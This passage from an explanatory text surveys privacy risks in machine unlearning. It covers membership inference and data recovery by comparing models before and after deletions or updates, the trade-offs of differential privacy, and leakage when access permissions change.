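People whose records stay in the data can be at risk too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained image classifiers without 5% of their training photographs and tried to identify the photographs that remained. Confidence in the correct label usually stayed high for these photographs after retraining, but changed more for photographs that neither the original nor the retrained model had trained on.

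| Test | Old model only | New model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted news text recovered exactly, Phi-1.5 | 10.1% | 0.4% | 22.4% |
| Deleted news text recovered exactly, Llama2-7B | 38.4% | 1.3% | 43.8% |
| Deleted synthetic medical notes recovered exactly | 14% | 0% | 21% |
| Correct membership guesses, CIFAR-10 photographs that remained | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct membership guesses, house-number photographs that remained | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

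The first three rows come from Wu and colleagues. The last two come from Xue and colleagues, in whose tests guessing would score 50%. In the CIFAR-10 test, retraining lowered accuracy on new photographs from 81% to 67%, so an unusually large difference between the two models may have helped the attacker. But seeing both models still helped considerably in the house-number test, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

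Xue and colleagues call the extra information the "privacy knowledge gain" and define it as the mutual information between membership and the behavior of both models, minus the mutual information between membership and the behavior of one model. According to their theorem, the gain is positive exactly when the deletion changes the model's behavior differently for members and non-members. Their proof also requires this difference to provide information that a single model doesn't already reveal.

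### Saved answers and frequent updates

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that comparisons like these are usually impossible because companies take the old model offline as soon as they update it, so it studies what the new model reveals on its own. That is enough only if observers kept nothing from the old model. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker may have saved the old model's probabilities during an earlier attempt. If the developer published the weights, people may still have the whole model. Taking the old model offline can't undo the damage, but it can limit it, because observers can no longer choose new queries to the old model after seeing the new one.

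Updates that add records can also leak information. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) ranks phrases by how much their probability rises between two versions of a model, since those with the largest increases are most likely to come from the new data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) extends its attack on deletions to models that gain and lose records at the same time. The attack outperforms ordinary membership inference, especially on models that generalize well, which are usually the hardest to attack.

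Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) prove in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker who sees every version of a simple average can infer membership better than one who sees only the last. The versions just before and after a record is added are the most informative. For example, if a clinic publishes its patients' exact average blood pressure after 999 patients and again after 1,000, anyone can calculate the last patient's reading by multiplying each average by the number of patients and subtracting. A thousand patients later, the latest average alone would reveal very little about that person. Michel and colleagues also found stronger attacks on trained models, including those trained with DP-SGD.

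*Timing is Everything* (November 2026) considers models whose developers continually add and remove records. It points out that earlier attacks that handled only additions or a single removal don't directly apply to these models. The trace for such a model has to include which version gave each answer, and a certificate for one version doesn't cover the others.

### Three promises about a deleted record

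A company that agrees to delete a record may be promising that the new model is the same as if the record had never been used, that the old and new models together reveal little about the record, or that past observers no longer know what it contained. Each promise needs a different kind of evidence.

Retraining from scratch without the record can guarantee that the new model does not depend on it, if the developer finds every copy and doesn't reuse settings chosen using it. If only a separate adapter was trained on the record, only that adapter needs retraining. Faster methods that adjust the existing weights, known as approximate unlearning, usually don't provide this guarantee.

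Even full retraining can leave indirect traces of deleted data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bulletin board where an attacker removes Bob's record if Alice's message mentions Bob, and Charlie's record if it does not. After Alice's message is deleted, the remaining records still show whether she mentioned Bob.

A privacy guarantee for the original and updated models has to cover their outputs jointly. Cohen and colleagues show this with a version of the exclusive-or model. Their system releases a random string z and then, after someone deletes a record x, releases z ⊕ x, so the two outputs together reveal x even though neither does alone. Certifying that an answer would be the same without the record would avoid this problem, but a useful model cannot have such a certificate for every query.

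Differential privacy can provide this guarantee for all models and all queries. Suppose a developer trains each version with ε = 1, using fresh noise, and the decision to retrain does not depend on what the records contain. A record deleted after the first version affects only that version, so all the versions together can change an observer's odds about it by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If a record stays in the training data, each new version uses more of its privacy budget. After twelve monthly versions, simple addition gives a total ε of 12, which allows a factor of about 163,000.

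Deletion limits the risk to the person who leaves, but the retraining it causes can increase the risk to everyone else. Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase can be severe, using a task that a differentially private algorithm can perform safely once. The attacker owns a few dummy records, and the number of dummies in the data determines which statistics the system must publish. Each time the attacker deletes a dummy, the system retrains and publishes different statistics about everyone else, until the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The task is contrived, but the theorem shows that perfect retraining does not by itself protect the people who remain.

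One proposed definition protects the people whose records remain. It requires that someone who has only the first output and the deleted records be able to simulate all the later outputs, so the later outputs reveal nothing further about the remaining records. A system satisfies this definition if it publishes a noisy total once and then subtracts the exact value of each deleted record, and its error does not grow with the number of deletions. But the difference between consecutive totals reveals the deleted value, because both totals contain the same noise. Protecting the people whose records are deleted as well requires more noise as deletions accumulate.

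The experiments suggest that protecting both groups can make models much less useful. When Xue and colleagues added noise during training, their attack fell to between 51% and 53%, but the models' accuracy dropped by 33 to 43 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also found that enough noise to stop their attack removed nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. These results don't rule out better private training, but they show that a developer cannot assume this protection will have little effect on performance.

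Changing a model cannot erase what people have already learned from its answers. A contract might require customers to destroy saved answers, but the updated model cannot enforce this. Cohen and colleagues discuss a strict definition of deletion, by Garg and colleagues, under which everything other people see must be nearly the same as if the person had never contributed the record. A public bulletin board cannot meet this definition, because people may read a message before its author deletes it. A model can meet it only if it revealed almost nothing about the record before the deletion, so the developer has to protect the record before anyone asks to delete it.

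### Access labels that change

Systems that separate data by user group can respond quickly to a withdrawn permission. If a doctor loses access to a file, a retrieval system can leave it out of the next search, and a system with an adapter for each domain can stop using an adapter for that doctor. If each model is instead trained for a whole group, the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model for every group that includes the doctor.

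The doctor can still compare answers from before and after the change. In a strictly separated system, the comparison reveals only information from files the doctor had permission to read at the time, by the same induction as for permitted facts. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for computer systems, that access controls can enforce a policy that changes over time.

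The proof has to cover stored copies and summaries too. Ahmadian and Balliu describe a hospital that copies a patient's data while it has permission. After the patient leaves and withdraws permission, a new doctor joins and gets access to the hospital's data, including the copy. A language model could cause the same problem if it wrote a summary of the patient's file and the system labeled the summary as ordinary hospital data. To prevent this, the system would have to keep the patient's label on the summary and any adapter trained on it, and update those labels when the patient withdraws permission.

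A change of permission can itself disclose private information. Ahmadian and Balliu assume that observers cannot see policy changes, but a doctor would notice if the system stopped using a file. If the hospital restricts a file whenever the patient tests positive for HIV, a doctor who loses access can infer the diagnosis. Restricting every patient's file on the same schedule would avoid this, because the timing would not depend on anyone's test result.
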